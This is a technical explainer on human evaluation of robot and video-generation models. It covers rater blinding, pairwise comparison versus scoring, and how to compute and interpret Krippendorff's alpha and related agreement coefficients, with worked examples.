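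Some quality checks fall between these two kinds of removal. Experts working with Ying and colleagues inspected samples of the finished work, sent back any batch with less than 80% of the sampled answers correct, and corrected labels they considered inconsistent or ambiguous. This may well produce cleaner labels, but any agreement calculated afterwards would partly reflect the experts' opinions. Milani and colleagues removed answers based on the quality of the written reasons, which is easier to defend. The safest course is to set the removal rules before anyone sees the votes, and to report agreement with and without the removed answers.

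### What blinding can't hide

Raters can sometimes recognise an agent even when its name is hidden. In the WORLDJEN study, clips from one video generator, Veo 3.1 Fast, lasted about eight seconds, while those from the other five lasted about five. Veo appeared in a third of the comparisons and ranked first. Inbasekar and colleagues argue that hidden names and random placement made it infeasible for a rater to favour a particular model. But raters could have recognised Veo by its clip length, which weakens that argument, particularly because the co-author cast 28% of the votes. Nothing suggests that anyone used clip length to favour Veo, and it may simply have made the best videos. Raters may also have liked longer clips for their own sake, and the study can't separate these two explanations.

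Raters can recognize a robot policy by how it moves. For example, a rater could probably learn to pick out the policy that Jangir and colleagues saw lowering its arm slowly onto the workbench. Researchers can check for this by asking raters at the end of the study which videos they think came from the same agent. If raters do better than chance, the blinding has partly failed, although this doesn't prove that recognizing an agent changed their votes.

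Raters can also respond to a policy's style without recognising which policy it is. In the study by Atreya and colleagues, evaluators sometimes preferred one of two policies with equal progress scores because it acted more quickly or confidently. Hiding the policies' names doesn't prevent this, since raters can still see the speed in the video.

Blinding and random placement also can't remove bias from the camera angle or the choice of tasks. A camera level with the tabletop may hide whether the carrot is on the plate or leaning against the rim, which would benefit an arm that tends to leave it on the rim, whichever side its video appears on. A set of instructions that rewards fast movement will favour a faster arm even if raters don't know which system they are watching.

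Tastes that most raters share are the hardest to detect, because they don't show up as disagreement or as a preference for one side. Researchers can test for a particular taste by changing only the relevant feature of a video. For example, they could show raters the same successful attempt at normal speed and slightly faster, with random placement and no mention of the change. If the faster version consistently wins, raters are rewarding speed itself, and part of the quick arm's score may reflect its speed rather than what it did with the carrot.

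## Do raters agree more when they compare than when they score?

Side bias can't arise if raters watch and score one video at a time. A rater might give the slow arm 4 out of 5 for putting the carrot on the plate and the quick arm 2, and researchers could then rank the arms by average score. Many researchers prefer comparison because they expect raters to agree more when comparing than when scoring. Experiments that tried both methods only partly support that expectation.

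### The case for each method

Scores are only comparable if raters use the scale in the same way. Suppose one rater gives the slow arm 4 and the quick arm 2, while a stricter rater gives them 3 and 1. Their scores differ, but both would choose the slow arm in a comparison. *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026), a study of experts judging aesthetic quality, shows how large such differences can be. The experts' average scores ranged from 2.30 to 3.65, and the share of their scores at either end of the scale (1 or 5) ranged from 10% to 81%. Their rankings were closer to the group's consensus when they compared than when they scored. They still differed in how often they called ties when comparing, with some experts never doing so and others doing so in up to a quarter of their answers.

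Comparison can also separate attempts that get the same score, as Atreya and colleagues found.

Shah, Parekh and colleagues (2014), in *When is it Better to Compare than to Score?*, ran seven online experiments with 100 people each. Some participants estimated numbers, such as people's ages from photographs or the distances between cities. Others saw the same questions in pairs and picked the one with the larger answer. The researchers turned the estimates into comparisons so that they could count errors the same way. In all five experiments with a known answer, people who compared directly made fewer errors. The difference was small for ages (13% against 17%) but large for distances (17% against 46%, when guessing would give 50%). In the other two experiments, which had no correct answers, people who compared disagreed slightly less. People evidently don't compare things by estimating each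 one and checking which number is larger, because the two error rates would then have been about the same.

A vote between two videos provides at most one bit of information, while a score from 1 to 5 can provide up to 2.3 bits. Shah, Parekh and colleagues therefore recommend comparison only when votes are sufficiently less noisy than scores, and suggest checking this with a small pilot on items whose answers are known.

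Scores also show when both attempts failed, which a vote can hide. For this reason, *AVGen-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for AI-generated video with sound, uses separate scores for on-screen text but comparisons for speech quality.

Scoring takes less viewing than comparing when there are many agents. Scoring one attempt by each of six agents means watching six videos, but comparing every pair of agents takes 15 comparisons, or 30 viewings. The difference is smaller in practice because a ranking doesn't require comparing every pair.

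### A direct test on gesturing avatars

Wolfert and Kucherenko (2021), in *To Rate or Not To Rate*, tested both pairwise comparison and scoring on the same clips of an avatar gesturing as it spoke. They registered their hypotheses and methods before collecting data, which made it harder to pick a favorable analysis afterwards. The full version of the software generated gestures from both the sound and the text of the speech, while two reduced versions used only the sound or only the text. Each pair showed gestures from the full version and a reduced version for the same sentence.

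Each rater judged ten pairs by both methods, and the order of the methods varied between raters. When comparing, they chose the avatar that moved in a more human-like way or said the two were equal. When scoring, they rated how human-like each clip was from 1 ("not at all") to 5 ("extremely"). The researchers recruited 130 people and kept the 100 who passed the attention checks.

| Measure | Scores | Comparisons |
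|---|---|---|
| Reliability of the average of 12 raters | 0.62 | 0.77 |
| Agreement between individual raters, corrected for chance | 0.14 | 0.23 |
| Time per page of two clips | 31 seconds | 25 seconds |

On both agreement measures, 1 is perfect and 0 means no reliable agreement. Raters agreed more when comparing than when scoring on both measures, by more than chance would readily explain, but individual raters agreed only weakly under either method. The figures in the first row are much higher than those in the second mainly because averaging cancels out much of the noise in individual answers. The standard Spearman–Brown formula predicts that averaging 12 answers raises a reliability of 0.14 to about 0.66 and one of 0.23 to about 0.78, close to the figures in the first row.

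The time saving is less convincing. Raters could play both clips at once when comparing but had to play them one at a time when scoring, which may account for much of the six seconds.

The two methods ranked the clips similarly but not identically, with a rank correlation of 0.44 (0.46 with ties included). Ignoring ties, 0.44 means that the methods put about 72% of all pairs of clips in the same order. Some of the mismatch probably comes from the methods themselves, because a good clip can score well and still lose to a better one. With both methods, the full version of the software had a larger advantage over the sound-only version than over the text-only one. Wolfert and Kucherenko found no strong reason to prefer either method overall, even though raters agreed more when comparing.

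The avatars weren't carrying out instructions, so raters had no visible result to check, such as whether a carrot ended up on the plate. Raters may agree much more when scoring a task with a visible result than when scoring human-likeness, which would leave less room for comparison to increase agreement.

### A study that points the other way

Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025), in *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, found no such advantage. They asked 33 people on a graduate computer science course to judge language models' responses to 720 prompts, with two people judging each prompt. The same people scored each response from 1 to 5 and, at a different time, said which of the two they preferred, if either, and by how much.

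Agreement corrected for chance was 0.48 for the scores and 0.43 for the preferences. Scores and preferences are different kinds of answer, so Dsouza and Kovatchev also worked out which response each person scored higher. On that basis, agreement was practically the same, at 0.38 for scores and 0.40 for preferences.

In uncorrected percentages, two people gave the same answer 59% of the time when comparing and 54% of the time when their answers were inferred from their scores. They also favoured opposite responses more often when comparing (19% against 14%). Both rates were higher because comparison left fewer cases in which one person had a preference and the other had none.

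Raters also disagreed on different items in the two formats. Dsouza and Kovatchev marked an item as ambiguous if two people's answers were at least three points apart. The overlap between the ambiguous items in the two formats was only 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1, so an item that is hard to score is evidently not always hard to compare.

The results may differ because the gesture raters had a single question about human-likeness, while Dsouza and Kovatchev deliberately left "quality" undefined. If one response is more helpful and the other safer, a rater who sees them together still has to decide whether helpfulness or safety matters more. Raters face the same problem with the carrot pair when they don't know whether to reward the result or the movement.

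A small study of image captions also found that raters agreed more when comparing than when scoring. Minni, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Modeling Image-Caption Rating from Comparative Judgments*, had eight people score ten captions and make two sets of ten comparisons. After the researchers converted the scores into comparisons, two raters agreed 85% of the time on average. They agreed 95% of the time when directly comparing captions of different images, and 90% when comparing two captions of the same image. The 95% is partly due to easy pairs, whose captions were on average 2.57 points apart in quality according to earlier ratings. The 90% is better evidence, because those pairs were only 1.16 points apart, slightly closer than the captions in the scoring task. But ten questions per task are too few to be conclusive.

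### How embodied studies deal with noisy scores

Researchers who need scores can collect several for each video. *SIMA 2* (2025) describes a Google DeepMind agent that follows instructions in 3D video games. Where the team couldn't easily write a program to check success, people watched a recording and marked it as a success or a failure. Raters didn't always agree, so the team collected five independent ratings per video.

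If each rater is right 80% of the time and makes mistakes independently of the others, the majority of five raters will be right 94% of the time. Combining ratings makes the verdict more reliable, even though individual raters agree with each other no more often. Extra ratings don't help if all the raters make the same mistake.

Training raters is another option. In *RoboJudge* (Ma, Qi and colleagues, 2026), 20 graduate-level raters completed four training rounds before the main work, each drawing on 100 practice videos. Reviewers checked their answers against written definitions and gave feedback on disagreements. The raters scored videos from 1 to 5 for physical realism and, separately, for how well each video followed an instruction. AI video generators had made most of the project's videos, including all 800 in the test set, so the raters were mainly judging generated robot and hand movements,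 not rollouts by an agent.

| Training round | Same score | Within one point | Average difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 32.8% | 76.2% | 0.98 points |
| 2 | 39.0% | 78.1% | 0.97 points |
| 3 | 38.3% | 81.2% | 0.85 points |
| 4 | 52.9% | 92.1% | 0.58 points |

Most of the improvement came in the last round. Feedback plausibly caused this, but easier videos could have had the same effect, and there was no untrained group for comparison. Even after training, two raters gave different scores almost half the time, though the scores were rarely far apart. For the test set, Ma and colleagues had a second person review each rater's answers and an expert make the final decision.

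### Why raw percentages mislead

The 52.9% from *RoboJudge* may not be directly comparable with a figure from a study that used votes. In *R2S-Eval*, three raters judged 200 pairs of robot videos in simulations built from real scenes, and had to choose one video from each pair. All three agreed on 80% of the pairs. When they split, two of them still agreed, so two raters gave the same answer about 87% of the time on average (80% plus a third of the remaining 20%).

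But people who answer at random agree half of the time when there are two options, and a fifth of the time when there are five equally common ones. To correct for this, we can subtract chance agreement from observed agreement, then divide the result by the difference between perfect agreement and chance agreement.

| Measure | Observed | By chance | Share of possible gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| *R2S-Eval*, same vote | 87% | 50% | 73% |
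| *RoboJudge*, same score | 53% | 20% | 41% |
| *RoboJudge*, within one point | 92% | 52% | 84% |

Voting looks better than scoring if only identical scores count as agreement, and worse if scores one point apart also count. Neither result shows which method is more reliable. The chance figures assume that raters use every answer equally often. If raters favour the middle of the scale, they will agree more by chance. For example, if 40% of scores are 3, 20% each are 2 and 4, and 10% each are 1 and 5, two scores drawn at random will be within one point of each other 66% of the time. Krippendorff's alpha instead calculates chance agreement from how often raters used each answer.

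Correcting for chance doesn't make the videos equally hard to judge, either. In a third of the *R2S-Eval* pairs, one robot succeeded and the other failed, which probably made many of those choices easy. Gesture research has the same problem. *Towards a GENEA Leaderboard* (2024) examines 12 publications whose methods include forced choices, votes with ties and five-point scores, and concludes that results from such studies can't be compared directly.

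In a fair test, the same people judge the same videos by both methods, and researchers convert their scores into implied votes. Researchers must also decide how to treat pairs that someone scored equally. Minni and colleagues left such pairs out, Dsouza and Kovatchev counted them as "no preference", and Shah, Parekh and colleagues counted each as half an error where the answer was known. Leaving them out makes scoring look better than it is, because equal scores are most likely on the hardest pairs.

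### Choosing a method, or using both

Comparison is better when a study has only a few agents, their attempts are similar in quality, and the aim is to find out which is better. Scoring is better when there are many agents or readers need to know how often each one succeeds. Wolfert and Kucherenko recommend labelling every point on the scale and showing raters examples of poor and excellent performance before they start.

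For agents that follow instructions, collecting both comparisons and scores is usually worthwhile, and the extra questions add little work because the rater has already watched both videos. *SIMA 2* collected side-by-side comparisons as well as success ratings. It also used an AI model to score attempts from 0 to 100, and adjusted the model's instructions until the scores matched people's preferences on a small set of pairs.

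*A Very Big Video Reasoning Suite* (2026) also describes collecting both votes and five-point scores, for AI-generated videos of reasoning tasks. The researchers used the scores to check the votes and resolve contradictions. This can discard useful information, because a contradiction isn't necessarily a mistake. In the study by Dsouza and Kovatchev, the same person's scores and stated preference did not match 40% of the time, and favoured opposite responses 12% of the time. A rater who gives the slow arm the higher score for following the instruction but votes for the quick arm may be rewarding smoother movement. Researchers should keep both answers and read the rater's written reason before correcting either.

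## How are disagreement scores and Krippendorff's alpha calculated?

Suppose three raters watch the carrot pair. Two vote for the slow arm and the third votes for the quick arm. Of the three possible pairs of raters, one agrees and two disagree, so the disagreement score for this video pair is 2/3, or about 0.67. To calculate Krippendorff's alpha, researchers average these scores over all the video pairs and compare the average with the disagreement they would expect by chance.

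### Disagreement on one video pair

If *a* of *m* raters vote for one video and *b* vote for the other, the disagreement score is 2*ab* / [*m*(*m* − 1)]. When raters must choose one of the videos, the score can only be 0 or 2/3 with three raters, and 0, 0.4 or 0.6 with five.

Other measures can also describe how raters split on a video pair. The share of dissenters is the fraction of raters who voted against the majority. Vote entropy measures, in bits, how unpredictable a randomly chosen vote on that pair is.

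| Split | Disagreement score | Share of dissenters | Vote entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unanimous | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4–1 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.72 |
| 2–1 | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0.92 |
| 3–2 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.97 |

A 2–1 split has a higher disagreement score than a 3–2 split, although a smaller share of raters dissented, so comparing the scores of two video pairs with different numbers of raters is misleading. Averages over many pairs don't have this problem. If every rater has an 80% chance of voting for the slow arm, the disagreement score will average 2 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.32 however many raters there are. The share of dissenters would average 0.16 with three raters and 0.19 with five.

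With only a few raters, a single score is a rough guide to how divisive a video pair is. Three raters will split 27% of the time even if 90% of people would choose the slow arm, and they will be unanimous 25% of the time if opinion is evenly divided. The *Navigation Turing Test (NTT)* (2021) asked people which of two video game characters was more likely to be controlled by a human. In each of its two studies, 30 people judged the same ten video pairs. With 30 raters, the score has 16 possible values, enough to distinguish a mildly divisive pair from an evenly divided one.

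Researchers can also use the scores to find video pairs that need a second viewing, which can correct raters' oversights. In *RoboGrade* (2026), two people compared 200 pairs of robot attempts. A review of the pairs they disagreed on found that they had sometimes missed a brief retry or a harmful event.

"Disagreement" has no standard definition, so it helps to check how each study defines it. *WorldReasonBench* (2026), a test of AI video generators, uses the gap between the highest and lowest score that a video received. By that measure, scores of 4, 4, 4, 4 and 1 show as much disagreement as scores of 4, 4, 1, 1 and 1. Other studies report agreement instead. *GAMEGO* (2026), which had six people compare computer-generated games, reports how often two reviewers gave the same answer. If every compared pair has the same number of votes, this rate equals one minus the average disagreement score.

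### From disagreement scores to alpha

The communication scholar Klaus Krippendorff developed alpha for studies in which several people classify the same material. It has two ingredients. Observed disagreement is the average disagreement score, weighted by the number of votes on each video pair. Expected disagreement is the chance that two votes differ if we draw them at random from the whole study, ignoring which video pairs they belong to. As Krippendorff (2011), in *Computing Krippendorff's Alpha-Reliability*, defines it,

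alpha = 1 − observed disagreement / expected disagreement.

Alpha is 1 if raters never disagree. It is 0 if two votes on the same video pair differ as often as two votes picked at random from the whole study, in which case one rater's vote doesn't help predict another's. It is negative if votes on the same pair differ even more often than that.

For a forced choice with *n* votes, of which *n*₁ are for one answer and *n*₂ for the other, expected disagreement is 2*n*₁*n*₂ / [*n*(*n* − 1)]. With more than two possible answers, we add up one such term for every pair of different answers. This is the nominal version of alpha, in which all differences between answers count equally. The formula has *n* − 1 because only *n* − 1 votes remain after the first draw. Using *n* − 1 instead of *n* makes a tiny difference in a study with thousands of votes, but a noticeable one in a small study.

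In this example, three raters each judge the same ten video pairs of the slow arm and the quick arm, and must choose a winner for each pair. A computer has picked the sides at random, and all three raters see the same layout. The table gives the votes on each pair, with the totals in the last row.

| Video pairs | Side of slow arm | Left–right votes | Slow–quick votes | Disagreement score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
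| 1, 2, 3 | Left | 3–0 | 3–0 | 0 |
| 4, 5 | Right | 0–3 | 3–0 | 0 |
| 6 | Left | 0–3 | 0–3 | 0 |
| 7, 8 | Left | 2–1 | 2–1 | 2/3 |
| 9, 10 | Right | 1–2 | 2–1 | 2/3 |
| All ten | | 15–15 | 23–7 | 0.267 on average |

Raters were unanimous on six pairs and split on four, so observed disagreement is (4 × 2/3) / 10 = 0.267. If we record each vote as "left" or "right" (side coding), there are 15 of each. Expected disagreement is (2 × 15 × 15) / (30 × 29) = 0.517, so alpha is 1 − 0.267/0.517 = 0.48. Raters disagreed about half as often as they would have by chance.

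Readers can sometimes do this calculation for a study that doesn't report alpha. If left and right received about the same number of votes, the chance-corrected figure of 73% for the reconstructed scenes in *R2S-Eval* corresponds to an alpha of about 0.73. The same three raters also judged 200 pairs from LIBERO, a suite of simulated manipulation tasks, and were unanimous on 78.5% of them. With three raters and a forced choice, average disagreement is two-thirds of the share of split pairs, or about 14.3% for LIBERO. If the votes were again balanced, alpha is about 0.71.

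This shortcut only works for simple designs. Other designs require a record of every vote, including the rater and the video pair. *WorldMark* (2026), a benchmark for AI models that generate interactive video worlds, had 40 people compare pairs of videos. Its records only show how often each person agreed with an automatic score, not which answer each pair received, so readers can't calculate how well the raters agreed with one another.

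### Coding votes by side or by agent

We can also record each of the 30 votes by the agent chosen (agent coding). The disagreement scores stay the same, because two raters who chose different videos also chose different agents. But there are now 23 votes for the slow arm and 7 for the quick arm, so expected disagreement falls to (2 × 23 × 7) / (30 × 29) = 0.370. With the same votes, alpha therefore falls to 1 − 0.267/0.370 = 0.28.

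Both figures are correct, but they measure different things. With side coding, alpha compares the raters with people who guess left or right without knowing anything about the arms, so it shows how consistently raters pick the same video. With agent coding, alpha compares them with people who know that the slow arm wins 77% of votes and vote for it that often without watching, so it shows whether raters agree on which attempts went better or worse than usual for that arm.

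If every vote had a 77% chance of going to the slow arm, whatever happened in the videos, two raters would disagree about 35% of the time. Agent-coded alpha would be close to 0, because the votes would contain no information about individual attempts. Side-coded alpha would be about 0.29, because raters would still share a preference for the slow arm.

In the ten-pair example, agent-coded alpha depends heavily on pair 6, the only pair the quick arm won. Without it, alpha would be −0.13. Each of the quick arm's four other votes came from a rater outvoted by the other two, so the remaining pairs would give no sign that raters agreed on when the quick arm did better.

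Agent coding only makes sense for a fixed pair of agents. Jangir and colleagues compared six policies. If each policy received a sixth of the votes, two votes drawn at random from the whole study would be for different policies 83% of the time. But raters choose between only two policies at a time, so even raters who tossed a coin would disagree 50% of the time. Their alpha would be 1 − 0.5/0.83, or 0.40, when it should be 0. Researchers with more than two agents can calculate agent-coded alpha separately for each pair, if there are enough votes, or use side coding for the whole study.

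Side coding can also produce errors if raters see different layouts, as they did in the EZCAM study of photographs. If one rater chooses the slow arm on the left and another chooses it on the right, they agree, but "left" and "right" would count as a disagreement. To avoid this, researchers can randomly label the two videos in each pair 1 and 2, keep those labels for every rater, and record the number of the video each rater chose.

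A reader who doesn't know how votes were coded can badly misjudge how often raters disagreed. In *PlaylistEval* (2026), a test of AI judges on very long videos, three people chose between two written answers to a question about a video. The intended winner appeared in a random position. It received 93% of votes, and alpha was 0.781. That alpha implies that raters split on about 16% of the questions if votes were coded by position, but only about 4% if they were coded as "intended" or "not intended".

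### Missing and unequal numbers of votes

Alpha doesn't require every rater to judge every video pair. A pair with two votes has less weight than a pair with three, and a pair with only one vote is left out of both observed and expected disagreement because there is no other vote to compare it with. In one of Krippendorff's examples, four people classify 12 items and 7 of the 48 possible answers are missing. One of the remaining 41 is the only answer for its item, so the calculation uses 40.

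Missing votes can change alpha a lot in a small study. If the dissenting rater's vote on pair 10 were missing, the other two would agree and side-coded alpha would rise from 0.48 to 0.60. If one of the two majority votes were missing instead, the pair would be split 1–1 and alpha would fall to 0.47.

Missing votes are a bigger problem when they are missing because a pair was hard to judge. In *UVE* (2025), a study of AI-generated videos, the original raters judged only pairs on which they felt confident, and the researchers discarded the rest. A different group later judged a random sample of the pairs that were kept. Their agreement was 0.80 on Fleiss's kappa, a coefficient similar to alpha, but it would probably have been lower with the discarded pairs included.

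Extra votes can distort alpha in the other direction. *WorldReasonBench* collects more ratings for any video with high disagreement and keeps the original ones, which is a sensible way to steady the average score. But suppose each of the four split pairs in the carrot example received two more votes, one for each arm. Each pair's disagreement score would fall as its split went from 2–1 to 3–2, yet alpha would also fall, from 0.48 to 0.39, because the split pairs would now have five votes each and the unanimous ones only three. Researchers who add votes this way should calculate alpha from only the votes they had planned before they saw any disagreement.

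### Ties and strengths of preference

Two raters who vote "left" and "tie" disagree less than two who vote "left" and "right". Alpha can account for this by assigning a distance to each pair of answers. For ordered answers, a simple method is to score left as −1, tie as 0 and right as 1, then square the difference between the two scores. This makes left and right four times as far apart as left and tie.

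Suppose the four dissenting raters in the ten-pair example had all voted "tie". The totals would be 13 votes for left, 13 for right and 4 ties. Alpha would be 0.58 if every difference counts equally and 0.85 with squared distances. Krippendorff also defines an ordinal distance that depends on how often raters used each answer. It also gives 0.85 here because left and right have equal totals.

Alpha values are hard to compare across studies that use different distances. *RTSGameBench* (2026) had four people play and compare pairs of generated strategy games, and treated win, tie and loss as an ordered scale. Alpha for their final preference was 0.58. *RARE* (2026) had people compare AI-written video scripts, with three votes per pair, and treated a tie as just another unordered category. Its alpha was 0.71. The raters in *RARE* may well have agreed more, but we can't tell from these two values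 alone.

"Both bad" doesn't fit on the line from left to right. A rater who votes "both bad" and one who votes "tie" agree that neither agent won, but may disagree about whether either one did what it was told. *VBVR-Pro* (2026), a test of AI video models on reasoning tasks, divides ties into those where both videos were good enough and those where both failed. With such votes, it is better to calculate alpha twice, once for the preference, with both kinds of tie in the middle, and once for whether raters thought both attempts had failed. Treating all four answers as unordered categories would make "left" as far from "tie" as from "right".

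"Unable to judge" should normally count as a missing vote. If it were an ordinary category, three raters given the same broken video would count as agreeing perfectly about the agents. *MultiWorldBench* (2026), which compares simulated worlds seen from several viewpoints, records "unable to judge" separately from "no meaningful difference".

Some studies ask how much better the winner was. Inbasekar and colleagues had raters choose a video and say whether it was slightly, clearly or much better, which gives six ordered answers. If we number the answers from 1 to 6 and square the differences, "much better" for opposite videos counts as 25 times as much disagreement as "slightly better" for opposite videos, which seems reasonable. But two raters who picked the same winner can count as disagreeing more than two who picked different winners, because "much better" and "slightly better" for the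 same video are two steps apart, while "slightly better" for opposite videos is only one. Researchers who mainly care about the winner should reduce the answers to left and right before calculating alpha.

Squared distances don't always produce a high alpha either. In *PlaySuite* (2026), six people rated 60 gameplay videos on a five-level scale of progress. Two raters were within one level of each other 93% of the time, yet alpha was only 0.62. Small disagreements can lower alpha considerably if answers about different videos are also close together.

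### How uncertain is alpha?

Alpha is calculated from a sample of video pairs, and another sample would give a different value. Researchers usually estimate this uncertainty with a bootstrap. They draw ten pairs at random from the original ten, allowing repeats, and calculate alpha for the new set, keeping all three votes with each pair. They repeat this thousands of times, then discard the lowest and highest 2.5% of the results. The range of the remaining values is a 95% confidence interval.

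For side coding, the interval runs from about 0 to 0.87, so ten pairs are far too few to distinguish weak from strong agreement. Agent coding has the same problem. About 35% of the random draws leave out pair 6, and alpha in those draws is almost always zero or negative.

A larger study gives a much narrower interval. If the 200 pairs from reconstructed scenes in *R2S-Eval* are independent, the interval around 0.73 is roughly 0.66 to 0.81. This still includes both 0.667 and 0.80, the thresholds researchers often use to judge alpha.

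Researchers should draw whole video pairs rather than individual votes, because votes on the same pair tend to be alike. Video pairs that share an instruction also tend to be alike. If twenty of them show robots putting a carrot on a plate from the same camera angle, raters may be unsure about all twenty for the same reason. In that case, researchers should draw whole instructions, each with all of its video pairs. *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (2026), which compared four automatic ways of scoring 2,160 attempts by AI agents, drew whole tasks 10,000 times because attempts at the same task resemble one another.

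Resampling video pairs shows how much alpha might change if the same raters judged new videos, but not how much it might change with new raters. If the three raters in the carrot example all came from the same robotics laboratory, even a very narrow interval would be little evidence of how well members of the public agree.

### Other agreement coefficients

Raw agreement is the simplest alternative. In the ten-pair example it is 73%, or one minus the observed disagreement of 0.267. It ignores chance, and not all studies calculate it the same way. *RealityBench* (Perrault, Takiar and colleagues, 2026) asked people whether photographs were good enough to document repair and installation work. It compared each rater with the majority of the other raters, and most raters matched that majority on 76% to 92% of the images. This method usually gives a higher figure than comparing two individuals.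 For example, if each rater is right 80% of the time and makes mistakes independently, two raters will agree 68% of the time, but one rater will agree with the majority of three others 74% of the time.

Cohen's kappa compares two raters at a time and corrects for the agreement expected by chance, which it estimates from how often each rater chose each option. In *VideoJudge* (2025), two people chose between written responses to instructions about videos and agreed 94.8% of the time. Kappa was 0.895, which implies that chance agreement was about 50%. With more than two raters, researchers can average kappa over every pair. *DeepResearchGym* (2025) did this for comparisons of AI-written research reports and reported an average of 0.87. Kappa is also common when two people classify written reasons. *Navigates Like Me* (2023) compared the movements of people and AI agents in a video game, and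 two researchers sorted raters' explanations into categories such as smooth movement and avoiding collisions. Their average kappa was 0.84, so they sorted the explanations similarly, but that kappa doesn't measure whether the raters agreed on which video was more human-like.

Fleiss's kappa works with three or more raters and, like alpha, calculates chance agreement from the combined totals. Its standard form requires the same number of votes on every pair and has no *n* − 1 correction, so it is slightly lower than alpha in small studies. Gwet's AC1 estimates chance agreement as 2*p*(1 − *p*) for two answers with shares *p* and 1 − *p*. This estimate falls as the votes become more one-sided, whereas the estimates in alpha and both kappas rise.

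| Measure | Side coding (15–15) | Agent coding (23–7) |
|---|---|---|
| Raw agreement | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| Krippendorff's alpha | 0.48 | 0.28 |
| Fleiss's kappa | 0.47 | 0.25 |
| Gwet's AC1 | 0.47 | 0.58 |

Changing from side coding to agent coding lowers alpha but raises AC1, because AC1 corrects much less for a shared preference for the slow arm. AC1 is therefore a poor measure of whether raters agree about individual attempts, and a high AC1 doesn't contradict a low alpha from the same votes.

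When raters make a forced choice and every pair has the same number of raters, readers can calculate alpha, Fleiss's kappa and AC1 from a study's published raw agreement and vote totals.

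## What do high and low values of alpha mean when votes are noisy?

Raters who pick the better video three times out of four produce an alpha of only 0.25, where 1 is perfect agreement. A few hundred of their votes can still be enough to show which agent is better. A high alpha can come from raters who all make the same mistake.

### From a rater's accuracy to alpha

Suppose one video in every pair is better, and each rater independently picks it with probability *p*. Two raters then disagree with probability 2*p*(1 − *p*). If the better video is on the left half of the time, left and right receive equal shares of the votes, so two votes drawn from the whole study differ 50% of the time. With side coding, then,

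alpha = 1 − 2*p*(1 − *p*) / 0.5 = (2*p* − 1)².

| Chance of picking the better video | Two raters agree | Side-coded alpha |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 0 |
| 60% | 52% | 0.04 |
| 75% | 62.5% | 0.25 |
| 80% | 68% | 0.36 |
| 90% | 82% | 0.64 |
| 90.8% | 83.3% | 0.667 |
| 94.7% | 90% | 0.80 |

Alpha falls so quickly because it compares two noisy votes, and noise in either one lowers it. A rater with *p* = 0.75 is halfway between guessing (*p* = 0.5) and perfection (*p* = 1), so two such raters have an alpha of 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25.

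*Tracing How Annotators Think* (2025), a study of how people read two texts before choosing between them, reports an alpha of 0.25. If the votes were forced choices with balanced sides, raters with *p* = 0.75 would produce this value, and two of them would agree 62.5% of the time. For comparison, the creators of an earlier dataset of text preferences reported 63% agreement with their annotators.

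In practice some pairs are easier than others, so alpha is the average of (2*p* − 1)² over all the pairs, and very different studies can have the same value. An alpha of 0.25 could mean that raters have a 75% chance of being right on every pair, or that they are always right on a quarter of the pairs and guess at random on the rest. With three raters per pair, these two cases look the same, because about 44% of pairs would be unanimous in both. With five raters, 4–1 splits would make up 41% of pairs in the first case but only 23% in the second. Researchers who have five or more votes per pair should therefore publish how often each split occurred as well as alpha.

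### Where 0.667 and 0.80 come from

Both thresholds come from Krippendorff's textbook *Content Analysis*. He recommends relying on data only if alpha is at least 0.80, and using data with an alpha between 0.667 and 0.80 only for tentative conclusions. He also advises researchers to set the threshold according to how serious the consequences of a wrong conclusion would be.

In content analysis, people sort material such as newspaper articles into categories, and researchers then treat those categories as facts about the articles. Often a single person sorts most of the material, and any error that person makes enters the data directly. It therefore matters a great deal whether someone else would have chosen the same categories.

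Researchers sometimes use each vote on a video pair as the correct answer for that pair, for instance to train an automatic judge. Krippendorff's thresholds are a reasonable guide in that case. But a ranking combines hundreds of votes, so it doesn't depend on any single vote being right.

Researchers who use a panel's majority verdicts should ask how well those verdicts would match another panel's. Suppose again that each rater is right 75% of the time on every pair. The majority of five raters will be right about 90% of the time, and alpha between two such panels would be 0.63. With nine raters per panel, the majority will be right 95% of the time and alpha rises to 0.81. Raters whose individual votes fall far below Krippendorff's threshold can therefore pass it as a panel. But larger panels don't help on pairs where opinion is evenly divided.

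Researchers also disagree about what to call a given value. In *Beyond Description* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025), three people annotated the same 1,000 questions and answers about videos of human actions. Alpha was 0.95 for multiple-choice questions and 0.82 to 0.84 for scores given to open answers. The paper describes any value above 0.67 as a high level of agreement, but other researchers call values from 0.67 to 0.79 "moderate" and anything lower "poor". *RTSGameBench* uses "moderate" for alphas between 0.51 and 0.62, which came from four raters comparing strategy games.

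A fixed threshold can also exaggerate small differences. In *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* (2026), two experts judged whether AI responses were politically neutral and, if not, which way they leaned. Alpha was 0.72 for neutrality, above the study's minimum of 0.67, and 0.65 for political lean, below it. Each value is based on at most about 160 responses, so chance could easily account for the difference.

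### A low alpha can accompany a clear winner

Suppose the slow arm makes the better attempt in each of 200 independent video pairs, but raters pick it only 60% of the time. If several raters judged each pair, alpha would be about 0.04, barely above chance. With one vote per pair, the slow arm would still win about 120 of the 200 votes. If the arms were equally good, it would win 100 on average, with a standard error of about 7.1 (the square root of 200 × 0.25). The 120 wins are 2.8 standard errors above that average, and a result this far from 100 in either direction would occur less than 1% of the time if the arms were equally good.

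If the errors in individual votes are independent, they largely cancel out when we add up the votes. They still make the lead look smaller than it is, since the slow arm was better in every pair but won only 60% of the votes.

*RIFT* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2026), a study of AI coding agents, shows something similar with real votes. Six agents each wrote a simulation of a room from a photograph, with working doors and drawers. Five people then compared the results for ten rooms without knowing which agent had made which. Two people voted on each of the 150 pairs, and they could choose either simulation or call a tie.

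| Question | Both raters gave the same answer | Rank correlation with automatic scores |
|---|---|---|
| Which scene is the better reconstruction? | 69.3% | 1.00 |
| Which scene is more ready for a robot to use? | 48.0% | 0.94 |

On the second question, people gave the same answer less than half the time, and three pairs of raters had a negative kappa. Their combined votes still ranked the agents almost exactly as the automatic scores did. The correlation was 0.94, which with six agents means that only two neighbours swapped places. The two were GPT-6 Astra, which won 91% of its votes excluding ties, and Claude Opus 5.5, which won 72%. The voters may have been right to rank Astra higher, because a simulated robot arm could open 94% of the doors and drawers it tried in Astra's scenes and 69% in Opus's.

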